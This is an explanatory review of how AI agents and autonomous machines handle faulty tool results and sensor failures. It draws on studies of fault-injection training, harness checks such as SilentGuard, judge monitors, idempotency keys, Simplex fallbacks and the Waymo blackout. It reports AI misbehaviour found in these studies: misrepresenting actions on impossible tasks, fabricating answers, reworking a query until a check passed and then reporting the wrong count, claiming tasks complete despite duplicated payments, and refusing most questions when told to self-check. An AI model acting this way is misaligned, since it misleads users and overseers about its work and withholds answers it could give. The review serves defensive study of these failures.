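On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, Qwen3-8B scored 42.75% after ordinary GRPO and 46.75% with this method. Its error recovery rate rose by an average of 5.7 points. Ordinary GRPO reached only 41.75% when given the same number of training updates, so the improvement didn't come from extra computation.

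Most of the gain depended on error messages that identified the mistake, since Qwen3-8B scored 44.0% when every failed call in training got the same general message. A silent fault produces no error message. The faults in this training were also the model's own bad calls, whereas a silently faulty tool may return a wrong value even when the call is correct.

Some of what the model learned could still help with silent faults. In one file-management task, an agent trained by Zhang and colleagues searched for a file before trying again, while one trained with ordinary GRPO used a parameter that didn't exist. Checking the actual state of the system would also reveal many silent faults, but the trained agent checked after it had received an error. Kaynar and colleagues' instruction to report unavailable data helped with loud faults but not with partial data, and training on visible errors may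 well have the same limit.

### Rewarding an admission of failure

OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 to admit when it couldn't do a task, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for saying so. In some tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return error codes. In others, it removed something the model needed, such as the image a question was about.

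OpenAI then measured how often the model's response misrepresented its actions or reasoning, which the report calls deception. The table compares GPT-5 with o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Coding tasks, some with impossible requirements | 47% | 17% |

These large improvements suggest that rewarding honesty about failure can work, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this reward. The tests also closely resemble the training. On AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark that includes unanswerable questions, the share of cases in which the model correctly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%.

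GPT-5 was also among the models that Asadi and colleagues tested with nonexistent images. The models' high average rate doesn't show GPT-5's own rate, but it suggests that a low rate on one set of missing images may not carry over to others.

OpenAI's tests with broken tools reveal little about how models handle silent faults. When a tool is disabled or returns an error code, the model has evidence that it lacks information and only has to be honest about it. If a tool silently returns only half the rows of a table, an agent that adds them up and reports the total is already being honest, even though the total is wrong.

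OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) instead measures deception in conversations representative of ordinary use. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each conversation, then labelled the new replies automatically. This is a better guide to how often deception occurs in practice, but the sample contains few broken tools unless they are common in ordinary use. The method would also miss most silent faults, because a plausible but wrong tool result looks normal to anyone who doesn't have the correct value.

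Newer models don't automatically get better at handling incomplete information. The same report found that GPT-5.4 asked for missing context in health conversations much less often than GPT-5.2, and OpenAI lists this as a weakness when information may be missing.

### What the training signal needs

The table compares the rewards or examples in four of these training methods.

| Training | Cases without faults | Plausible wrong results | Credit for honest failure |
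|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, GRPO | Half | Yes | No |
| Vuddanti and colleagues | 20% | No separate results | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary tool tasks | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Share not given | Not described | Yes |

None of these experiments shows what happens when training includes plausible but wrong tool results and also rewards agents for reporting a problem. Whether such training would work is unknown, but simple arithmetic shows some of what the reward would need.

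Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, an honest report of a real fault earns 0.5 and a needless refusal earns 0. An agent that can't yet tell good tool results from bad ones can only accept them all or decline them all, and the better choice depends on what fraction of training cases are faulty.

| Share of faulty cases | Accept everything | Decline everything |
|---|---|---|
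| 80% | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.025 |

If 80% of the cases were faulty, training would push the agent to refuse everything, making it useless with working tools. Preventing this through the reward alone would require a penalty of more than 5 points for a needless refusal. Including more clean cases is a gentler solution. Visible errors cause less trouble because the agent can tell faulty cases from clean ones, which may be why Vuddanti and colleagues could use so many faults. Ahmed and colleagues' vision-language model did learn to refuse needlessly, declining some questions that came with the right image.

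An honest report of failure should earn less credit than a correct answer, or the agent has no reason to look for another route. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an honest report of failure earns 0.5, and a retry works half the time. An agent that reports the failure at once earns 0.5. One that retries, and reports the failure only if the retry also fails, earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If an honest report earned a full point, both agents would earn 1.

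When scoring an agent, the trainer also has to check whether a reported failure is real. Fault injection makes this possible because the trainer knows which results are wrong and what the correct values were. Logs from ordinary use rarely contain that information, so a trainer who relied on them might reward an agent for reporting a failure in a tool that worked.

Training on silent faults is useful only if the agent could have found the error. If nothing the agent can see or look up contradicts a wrong value, penalising the agent for accepting it teaches general distrust of tools. The faults in ToolMaze would be more suitable because common sense can expose them. The training cases without faults should include results that are surprising but true, such as a price that halved overnight. Otherwise the agent could earn a high score by rejecting anything unusual instead of checking it.

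A fair test of the trained agent would use kinds of fault absent from its training. Zollicoffer and colleagues' image classifier, for instance, did well only on some kinds of corruption. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes between tests built before and after training, and states that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

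## Can checks outside the model stop faulty tool results?

Prompts and training both leave the model to decide whether to trust a tool result. The harness can make that decision instead, because every result passes through it before the model reads it. SilentGuard, the set of harness checks that Dip and colleagues developed, handles each result as follows:

1. The harness tests the result against the rules for that tool. If the result passes, the model receives it unchanged.
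2. If the result breaks a rule, the harness sends the same call once more. If the new result passes, the model receives that one.
3. If the new result also breaks a rule, the response depends on the kind of rule. An exact rule holds for any service that works correctly, so the harness withholds the value and tells the model that it failed the check. A rule learned from examples may itself be wrong, so the harness leaves the value in place and adds a warning.
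4. When the question asks for a count, the harness accepts only a number that has passed an exact check. It rejects any other number twice, then answers that the count can't be determined.

SilentGuard estimates a learned rule's false-alarm rate as 1 / (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of clean examples in which the rule held. It withholds a value only if this estimate is 1% or less, which requires at least 98 examples. In the experiments, no learned rule that raised an alarm had more than 52 clean examples, so these rules produced only warnings.

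### Checking a count with more queries

The exact rule for counts uses the fact that every record that meets condition A either meets condition B or doesn't. If *N* is the count that the service returns, then

*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A)

Suppose 120 records meet A, and 30 of those also meet B. A working service returns 30 for "A and B", 90 for "A and not B", and 120 for "A", so the first two counts sum to the third. A service that ignores B returns 120 for all three queries, and the sum fails. The harness can therefore detect the error without knowing the true count.

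A checker can test whether a search service applies a query correctly by comparing the number of records that match the query, the number that don't, and the total, but it has to repeat the test for each condition. Suppose the query is "A and B", the service applies B but ignores A, and 200 of the 400 records in the catalogue meet B. The query, its negation and a search with no conditions return 200, 200 and 400 records. The first two counts add up to the third, so the fault goes unnoticed. Testing A separately exposes it, because "A and B", "not A and B" and "B" all return 200, when the first two counts should add up to the third. Checking a query with *k* conditions this way takes 2*k* extra queries.

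Some wrong counts still satisfy the rule that the records inside and outside a batch must add up to the total. If a search for batch 1 also matches batches 10 to 19, the service might return 45 records in the batch and 75 outside it, which add up to the correct total of 120. The rule can also reject a correct count. If 10 records have no batch number, a database may leave them out of both groups, so the counts add up to only 110. Live data can also change between queries, although the rule held for all 25 queries Dip and colleagues tried on real services.

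### Evidence, permission and enforcement

The main experiment tested seven open models on 36 questions about how many records in a catalogue met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only a count, so the models couldn't inspect the records. The researchers introduced six kinds of silent fault, such as dropping the last condition, treating "and" as "or", or never reporting more than five records. Each fault affected every call in a run.

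| What the harness did | Wrong answers with a fault | Range across models | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Added a warning when the check failed | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Added a warning, with a prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the value (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

In a related test, a judge model rated each count as trustworthy or suspect. It sometimes saw the results of the extra queries. Its verdict either went to the agent as advice or determined whether the harness withheld the count. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

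| | Verdict as advice | Verdict enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the extra queries | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge with the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Enforcement made almost no difference without the extra queries, because a wrong count alone gave the judge little evidence of a fault. With the queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs. But when its verdict was only advice, agents reported the count anyway in 77.4% of the runs it flagged. They did take some notice of warnings. After an earlier version of the harness's warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

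Allowing models to abstain didn't help without evidence either. When models were told in the prompt not to trust tools blindly and were allowed to say that the count couldn't be determined, 73.3% of their answers were wrong.

The 1.7% partly follows from the design, since the harness rejects unverified counts and the count rule can detect all six faults. A more informative comparison is with a version that also accepted only verified counts but let the agent see the failed value. With that version, 8.8% of answers were wrong on average, and 24.8% were wrong for one model. In about half of those cases, the agent kept changing its query until one passed the check, then reported that count even though it answered a different question. This happened much less often when the harness withheld the failed value.

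### Frontier models

Dip and colleagues also tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The table gives the share of wrong answers when the catalogue was faulty.

| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning and permission | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Sol reported the most wrong counts without a guard but responded best to a warning. Luna did slightly worse with a warning than without one. A warning that works for one model may therefore not work for another, even within the same family.

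When told to run the check themselves, the three models gave wrong answers in only 2.5 to 6.9% of faulty runs. But their average accuracy with a working catalogue fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer most questions. SilentGuard, which runs the check in the harness, avoided these needless refusals, and average accuracy with a working catalogue was 98.1%.

### What withholding costs

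SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. With faults present, it reduced correct answers from the open models from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of this loss probably came from a fault that made the catalogue ignore "not". In the example above, a catalogue with this fault would correctly return 30 for "A and B" but would also return 30 for "A and not B", so the correct count would fail the check.

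The check also has to work on faults its designers didn't plan for. After finalizing the method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness without a model on 216 cases.

| Method | Wrong | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 61.1% | 38.9% | 0% |
| SilentGuard | 24.5% | 19.0% | 56.5% |
| Automatic repair | 47.2% | 36.6% | 16.2% |

SilentGuard's wrong answers all came from cases that passed the count check, for instance because the service matched words with the same stem as the search term. SilentGuard also withheld about half of the counts that would have been correct.

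Automatic repair recalculates a failed count by another route and releases the new value if that route passes its own check. It did well on the original six faults, with 57.3% of answers correct and only 3.0% wrong. On the new faults, the harness marked 49 wrong repaired counts as verified. One fault made the catalogue search only part of its data, and repair then released a wrong count in 34 of 36 cases. A second route through the same service can share the first one's fault, and marking a wrong count as verified may stop a user from checking further.

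### Risk against coverage

A system can make fewer mistakes by answering fewer questions. Dip and colleagues therefore compare methods on both coverage (the share of tasks that get an answer) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). The table combines their results with and without the original six faults, assuming that a fault occurs in a quarter of tasks.

| Method | Coverage | Risk |
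|---|---|---|
| No guard | 90% | 24.6% |
| Judge that sees the extra queries and advises | 91% | 24.0% |
| Automatic repair | 80% | 3.9% |
| SilentGuard | 67% | 3.3% |

In 1,000 tasks, an unguarded agent would give about 680 correct answers and 220 wrong ones. With SilentGuard, it would give about 645 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, so the guard would prevent about 200 wrong answers but lose about 35 correct ones. The real fault rate is unknown and may be far below a quarter. If so, SilentGuard would prevent fewer wrong answers, but it would also lose few correct ones, since it left accuracy unchanged when the catalogue worked.

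Whether to withhold or repair depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *λ* points and no answer earns nothing. On runs with one of the original faults, SilentGuard reduces correct answers by 14.0 percentage points and wrong ones by 72.3 percentage points, so it beats no guard if *λ* is more than 14.0 / 72.3, or about 0.2. It beats automatic repair on those faults only if *λ* is more than about 44, but on the new faults it does so if *λ* is more than 0.8. Repair is therefore a good choice when the designer knows which faults will occur, but risky otherwise.

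SilentGuard needs no model besides the agent's own, but its extra queries and retries take time. The average faulty run took 18.9 seconds, compared with 9.2 without a guard, and used almost three times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The harness could make fewer queries and still detect just as many faults by stopping at the first condition that fails.

### Rejecting a bad request before it runs

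Results on real services were better because the agent often had a way to recover. Dip and colleagues gave the seven open models questions about nine public research databases, along with documentation that gave the wrong name for one filter. Adding SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%.

The count rule contributed almost nothing to this gain. A simpler check, used alone, did as well, with 21.0% of answers wrong. It compares each parameter in a request with the service's published list and rejects any that isn't there. This turns a silent fault into a visible error, as the validator in the SilentProbe tests did, so the agent can correct its request.

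The check covers only what is in the published list of parameters. Some services put their filters inside a free-text query, so the check can't verify them. In another test, the documentation gave the right filter name but the wrong date format, and with this check alone every answer was wrong. The full SilentGuard also changes the filter's value to see whether the count changes. This reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but correct answers were only 2.9%, because SilentGuard didn't tell the agent which format to use.

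### Rules learned from clean results

Extra queries work only if the tool can answer them. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) instead describes a monitor that learns rules from clean results, which the tool returned when it was working. For example, if at least three clean results include a price and every price is above zero, the monitor learns that the price must be positive. It also learns which fields repeat part of the request (such as a flight number), which categories are normal, and which numbers have a fixed linear relationship. Each rule must hold in every clean result, and the clean results come from different tasks than the ones in the test.

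When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result unchanged and attaches a note that names the rule and lists tools that could do the same step. The agent can ignore the note. On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the notes raised the average completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. The prompt already included ToolMaze's general warning about faulty tools, so this gain was in addition to any benefit from the warning.

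The list of tools was the useful part of the note. In a separate test, the researchers attached a general warning to every result. The warning alone did not help agents, but adding the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. This may explain why warnings did so little in the catalogue experiment, where agents had no other working way to get the count. When Dip and colleagues added suggested tools to their warning, wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 37.2%. Correct answers also fell, from 14.1% to 9.8%, so the agents were declining to answer more often rather than recovering.

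Learned rules detect only faults that break a familiar pattern. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested their monitor on faults that someone who hadn't seen the rules had modelled on real incidents. It detected about 46% of them, compared with about 80% of the ToolMaze faults. In runs with one model, it caught 25 of 30 faults that showed up in structured values but only 6 of 27 that corrupted text plausibly. It caught none of the eight truncated results. The monitor didn't improve task completion either, although about two-thirds of the tasks succeeded without it despite the faults.

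In the catalogue experiment, agents with these notes still gave wrong answers 72.2% of the time. Even when the harness withheld every flagged count, 70.9% of answers were wrong, because the learned rules rarely flag a plausible count.

### Checking the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues built a Monitor that examines the agent's answer as well as its steps. After the first visible error, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, watches the run and can suggest up to five corrections. The Monitor then checks the final answer in four ways:

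- If the answer is a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved.
- Code searches the tool outputs for the answer's main values and objects if none of them appears.
- If the answer contains no value to check, the Monitor asks the agent to state its result.
- In the remaining cases, the model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one the user asked.

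The agent may revise its answer once after an objection. An early version of the check only asked the model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones, so the team moved most of the checking into code.

The Monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Some of the improvement probably came from advice during the run rather than the final check. The supervising model's prompt described the kinds of fault in the test and how to recover from each. Supervision added an average of 6.4 model calls per run.

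With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The Monitor starts checking only after a visible error, and a truncated result doesn't produce one. It never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. The final check couldn't help much either. In the revenue example, recalculating from the truncated rows gives the same wrong total of $32,000.

A more capable checker can still miss a faulty tool result if it sees only what the agent saw. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a search tool for a historical archive that reported "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 documents matched. The tool had a limit of 20, which its output didn't mention. In a wider test, three models judged 30 false answers about totals, search limits and estimates. They accepted all 30 when the tool's message omitted the relevant fact and rejected all 30 when the message included it.

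Asking verifiers a better question didn't make up for the missing information. In another test, they accepted 96% of false answers when asked whether the tool output supported them, and 98% when asked whether they were correct. When they also received the missing facts, they rejected every answer they were asked to check for correctness. The most direct remedy for truncation is therefore to have the tool report how many results it left out. In Jeffries's tests, agents made false claims about totals in 62% of answers with the original message, and in none with a message that gave the full total and warned that the list was incomplete.

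A check at the end of a task can also come too late. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had a model review finished customer-service tasks for an online shop. The model rejected 83 of 137 failed tasks and 16 of 92 successful ones. Rejecting a task stopped the system from treating it as complete, but any mistaken refund or cancellation had already gone through.

### Sending every call twice

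Blind retry needs no rules, because the harness sends every call twice and keeps the second result. Dip and colleagues compared it with SilentGuard on ToolMaze, where SilentGuard used only learned rules. The table gives average task success for the seven open models.

| Calls affected by the silent fault | No retry | Blind retry | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 39.9% | 60.4% | 47.6% |
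| First two calls | 32.5% | 56.0% | 46.4% |
| Every call | 25.6% | 27.0% | 24.4% |

Blind retry was clearly better than SilentGuard for short faults, contrary to the researchers' prediction. It replaces a bad result even if nobody notices the fault, while SilentGuard repeats a call only after a rule flags the result. Blind retry did little against lasting faults, leaving 74.4% of answers wrong in the catalogue experiment and 89.5% on the real databases.

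Repeating a search is usually harmless, but repeating an action may not be. On ToolMaze, blind retry repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 times for SilentGuard. A harness should therefore limit blind retries to calls that only read data.

Retrying an action is risky even after a visible error, because a payment, for example, can go through even if its confirmation is lost. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a wrapper that checks whether an action took effect before repeating it. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on another. This comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the researchers had told the agent without it to retry without checking.

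Checking whether a request went through before retrying doesn't help if the original is still on its way. An agent making a payment, for example, finds no record of it and sends another, and then both go through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this with simulated services for billing, email and other tasks. When only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they looked before retrying. When the request was delayed, they duplicated it in 56%. When the network delivered one request twice, the models received no error, and 74% of runs contained a duplicate. Across all models and faults, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

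Waiting before checking works if the longest possible delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes completed 99% of tasks without a duplicate. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour did so for only 84%.

An idempotency key, a unique label on a request, is a more reliable solution. The service carries out only one request with each label. In tests with four models, letting every action accept a key cut duplicates from 61% to 9% for delayed requests and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it before retrying. A harness could prevent both mistakes by attaching the keys itself.

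The service has to support such keys, and not every interface requires them. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one protocol, ACP, requires a key for purchases through its web interface but not through its version for MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

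## What is a safe fallback, and what should trigger it?

A language model agent can decline to answer when its harness withholds a suspect result, but a physical agent often can't safely do nothing. If the controller stops sending commands, a car keeps rolling, a drone falls, and a robot in mid-stride may topple over. Such agents need a fallback, a simpler or safer behaviour for when they can't trust their normal inputs.

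A fallback's safety depends on the state it leaves the agent in and the information it needs to get there.

| Fallback | Where it leaves the agent | What it still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes in its lane | Stationary, possibly in traffic | Almost nothing |
| Car pulls onto the shoulder | Stationary, out of traffic | Lane position, nearby cars, whether the shoulder is clear |
| Drone hovers | In the air, using up its battery | Tilt, height and position |
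| Drone lands | On the ground | Tilt, height and what is below |
| Four-legged robot stands still | Upright, if it was already balanced | Joint angles and tilt |
| Four-legged robot walks on without vision | Still moving | Joint angles, tilt and foot contact |

Fallbacks that end in a safer state often need more information, so the fault that makes a fallback necessary may also rule out the best one. A car with no working cameras can still brake, but it can't check that the shoulder is clear before pulling over.

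The same fallback can be safe in one state and dangerous in another. Braking to a halt is usually safe on a quiet street but not in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing. Hovering gives a drone's operator time to think, but a drone that has lost its position reading drifts with the wind. Cutting a drone's motors is safe only on the ground. A four-legged robot can stand still if its centre of mass is above the area between its feet, but mid-jump it has to land first. In the CAP simulations, a robot that kept walking without vision could climb stairs but not cross a gap.

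The earlier stopping threshold applies only if stopping does no harm when the data are bad, but a stop on a motorway is dangerous whether or not there is a fault. If every stop causes harm *c*, and carrying on with bad data causes harm *L*, the agent should stop only when the probability of a fault is above *c* / *L*. With *L* = 50, that is 2% on a quiet street where *c* = 1, and 40% on a motorway where *c* = 20. On a railway crossing, *c* may be greater than *L*, in which case the car should keep going even if a fault is certain.

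### Minimal risk conditions

In rules for automated driving, a minimal risk condition is the end state of a fallback. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the state's new rules, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The older wording was "low-risk operating condition", which didn't require the car to stop. California adopted new rules that April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026).

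Under the draft, a failure that affects driving triggers a fallback, and so does leaving the conditions the system was designed for. Degraded performance counts as a failure, so a frozen camera could qualify, but the car can respond only if something detects the fault.

UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on. The guidance doesn't specify where, but its examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that a vehicle needs a hierarchy of such conditions, because different faults leave it with different abilities.

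A car can reach this condition in an unsafe place. In April 2026, SAE, an engineering standards body, noted that the UN text neither defined a stop in an unsafe location nor required manufacturers to report one (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal). California's definition covers only the risk of a crash, but a stationary car that blocks an ambulance may do serious harm without crashing.

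### The Simplex design

Engineers often use a design called Simplex to hand control to a fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts. A high-performance controller, which may be too complex to verify, normally runs the machine. A monitor checks for an imminent breach of a safety limit. If it detects one, a switch gives control to a backup that guarantees a safe response. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies this design to learned controllers, which propose actions but keep control only as long as the monitor allows.

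The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the backup can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. A common rule shrinks the set of recoverable states by the most the machine's state could change in one time step. The monitor switches when the machine leaves this smaller set.

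Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 10 m/s, and its backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed *v* takes *v*² / (2 × 5) metres, which is 10 metres at this speed. The monitor checks ten times a second, and between checks the learned controller could accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In that tenth of a second, the car could travel 1.0 metre and reach 10.2 m/s, from which it needs 10.4 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore switch to the backup once the wall is less than 11.4 metres away.

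Real machines have many more variables, so their recoverable states are harder to work out. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews the options. Formulas engineers derive in advance take little computing time, but they can trigger the fallback sooner than necessary. Calculating the machine's reachable states as it runs takes more computation.

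*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace the advance proof that the backup is safe, so designers can use a neural network as the backup. Some designs also let the machine revert to the last plan that passed a safety check. If a sensor has just failed, that plan predates the fault, but it becomes less reliable as the world changes.

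### When the monitor shares the faulty sensor

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. That protection holds only if the monitor and the backup work correctly, and they can't if they receive the same false reading as the learned policy.

In the car example, suppose the speed sensor reads 8 m/s when the car is going 10. The monitor calculates that it can wait to switch until the wall is 7.5 metres away. The car can't stop in that distance, so it hits the wall at about 5 m/s. If the distance sensor instead freezes at 30 metres, the monitor never switches.

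A wider margin helps only when the error has a known limit. If the measured distance is never off by more than 2 metres, switching at 13.4 metres is enough. No fixed margin is enough for a frozen reading, because its error grows as the car approaches the wall.

The backup may also depend on the faulty sensor. Braking in a straight line doesn't require a camera, so it still works when the camera fails, as long as something else triggers it. A backup that uses a frozen camera image to steer onto the shoulder could hit another car.

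A false reading can also trigger an unnecessary fallback, as when two stuck sensors set off the Airbus A321's stall protection. The monitor therefore needs at least one source of information that is unlikely to fail together with the policy's sensors, and the backup should use as few sensors as possible.

Designers also have to decide when to return control to the learned controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that the traditional design never does. Their version can return control and retrain the learned controller after it proposes an unsafe action. The monitor in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) switches back once the system is safe and stable. That condition isn't enough after a sensor fault, because a car that has braked to a halt is safe and stable even if its camera is still frozen. The monitor should also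 require evidence that the sensor works again.

### Learned failure detectors

A monitor that checks speeds and distances won't show that a robot arm has failed to pick up a cup, so researchers have built detectors that estimate whether a robot is failing at its task.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced Sentinel, which runs two detectors in parallel. The robot's policy plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and plans again. One detector, called STAC, compares the overlapping parts of successive plans, on the theory that large changes signal coming failure. The other, a vision-language model, checks whether the robot is making progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also separates erratic behaviour from lack of progress.

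*SAFE* (2025) instead trains a small network to turn activations from the last layer of a vision-language-action model into a failure score. The training runs are labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong.

*SAFE* uses an alarm threshold that varies over the course of a run. It sets the threshold from the scores of successful runs, using conformal prediction, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs should ever cross it. This limit on false alarms assumes that new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The limit may not hold when *SAFE* is tested on new tasks, because the threshold was set on familiar ones.

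The table shows how often each detector gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one, on tasks outside its training data. Guessing would score 50%. "Feature distance" compares the model's activations with stored examples from successful and failed runs.

| Robot model and benchmark | SAFE | Feature distance | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 73.5% | 69.5% | Not applicable |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 80.4% | 84.6% | 85.3% |
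| π0, LIBERO | 73.3% | 70.3% | 47.9% |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 84.8% | 71.3% | 62.2% |

SAFE had the highest average, at 78%. STAC did best on one benchmark and no better than guessing on another, but it sampled only 10 plans per step in this test, compared with 256 in the original work. Even 10 samples made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, while SAFE added less than a millisecond.

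A score of 78% still leaves many errors. If the scores of failed and successful runs were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that raised false alarms in 10% of successful runs would catch only about 42% of failures. A threshold that raised them in 20% of successful runs would catch about 60%.

These scores also don't show whether the alarm comes in time, because they use the highest value from the whole run. *SAFE* compares the timing of its alarms with when a person judged each run to have gone wrong, and reports that it can detect failures early, potentially before they happen. In two examples on a real arm, however, the alarm came after the robot had got stuck or the object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm that late can prevent further damage, but it can't prevent the failure itself.

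*SAFE* tested its detector on task failures, not broken sensors, and a faulty sensor could mislead both the detector and the policy. The detector reads the policy's activations, which depend partly on the camera image, so a plausible false image might produce activations typical of success. STAC could miss a frozen camera if the unchanging image led the policy to make consistent plans. A progress monitor might detect that the scene never changes, and it would be more reliable with its own camera.

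### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they went through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then waits for an answer.

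Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that its cars had no notable problems for several hours after the first lights failed around noon. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and that Waymo logged as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

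The city's records show problems both before 5 pm and after the suspension. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm and had to move a Waymo car out of the way. Another stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm. The agency cautions that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

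Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts initially suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection to remote staff. In its filing, Waymo instead blamed the number of requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account fits that view, since the company had designed the cars to wait for an answer.

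### When many agents fall back at once

Waymo had about 70 remote operators for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A small team can support a large fleet if the cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once.

Suppose 800 cars each have a 1% chance per minute of asking for help, and an operator takes one minute to answer each request. The cars send about eight requests a minute, so 20 operators are almost always enough. If a blackout raises the chance to 5%, the cars send 40 requests a minute at first and a queue builds up. It stops growing when about 400 cars are waiting, because the other 400 send only 20 requests a minute, which the operators can just keep up with. Each car then waits about 20 minutes. Doubling the operators would remove most of the queue, and so would halving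 each car's chance of asking for help.

Waymo says it can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often, and that it has improved staffing for major incidents. It says a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights also triggers an internal alert. Asking less often also carries a risk, because more cars then cross dark junctions without a human check.

The cars also shared other resources. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, the surge in requests delayed answers on the first-responder hotline, so people trying to clear the stalled cars had trouble reaching Waymo. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis blocked others, which is hard to resolve if the company's system treats each car as independent.

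Suspending the whole service was also a fallback, and it came late. Waymo told a city hearing that it hadn't cancelled trips immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely. It had also found the power company's estimates of when power would return too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

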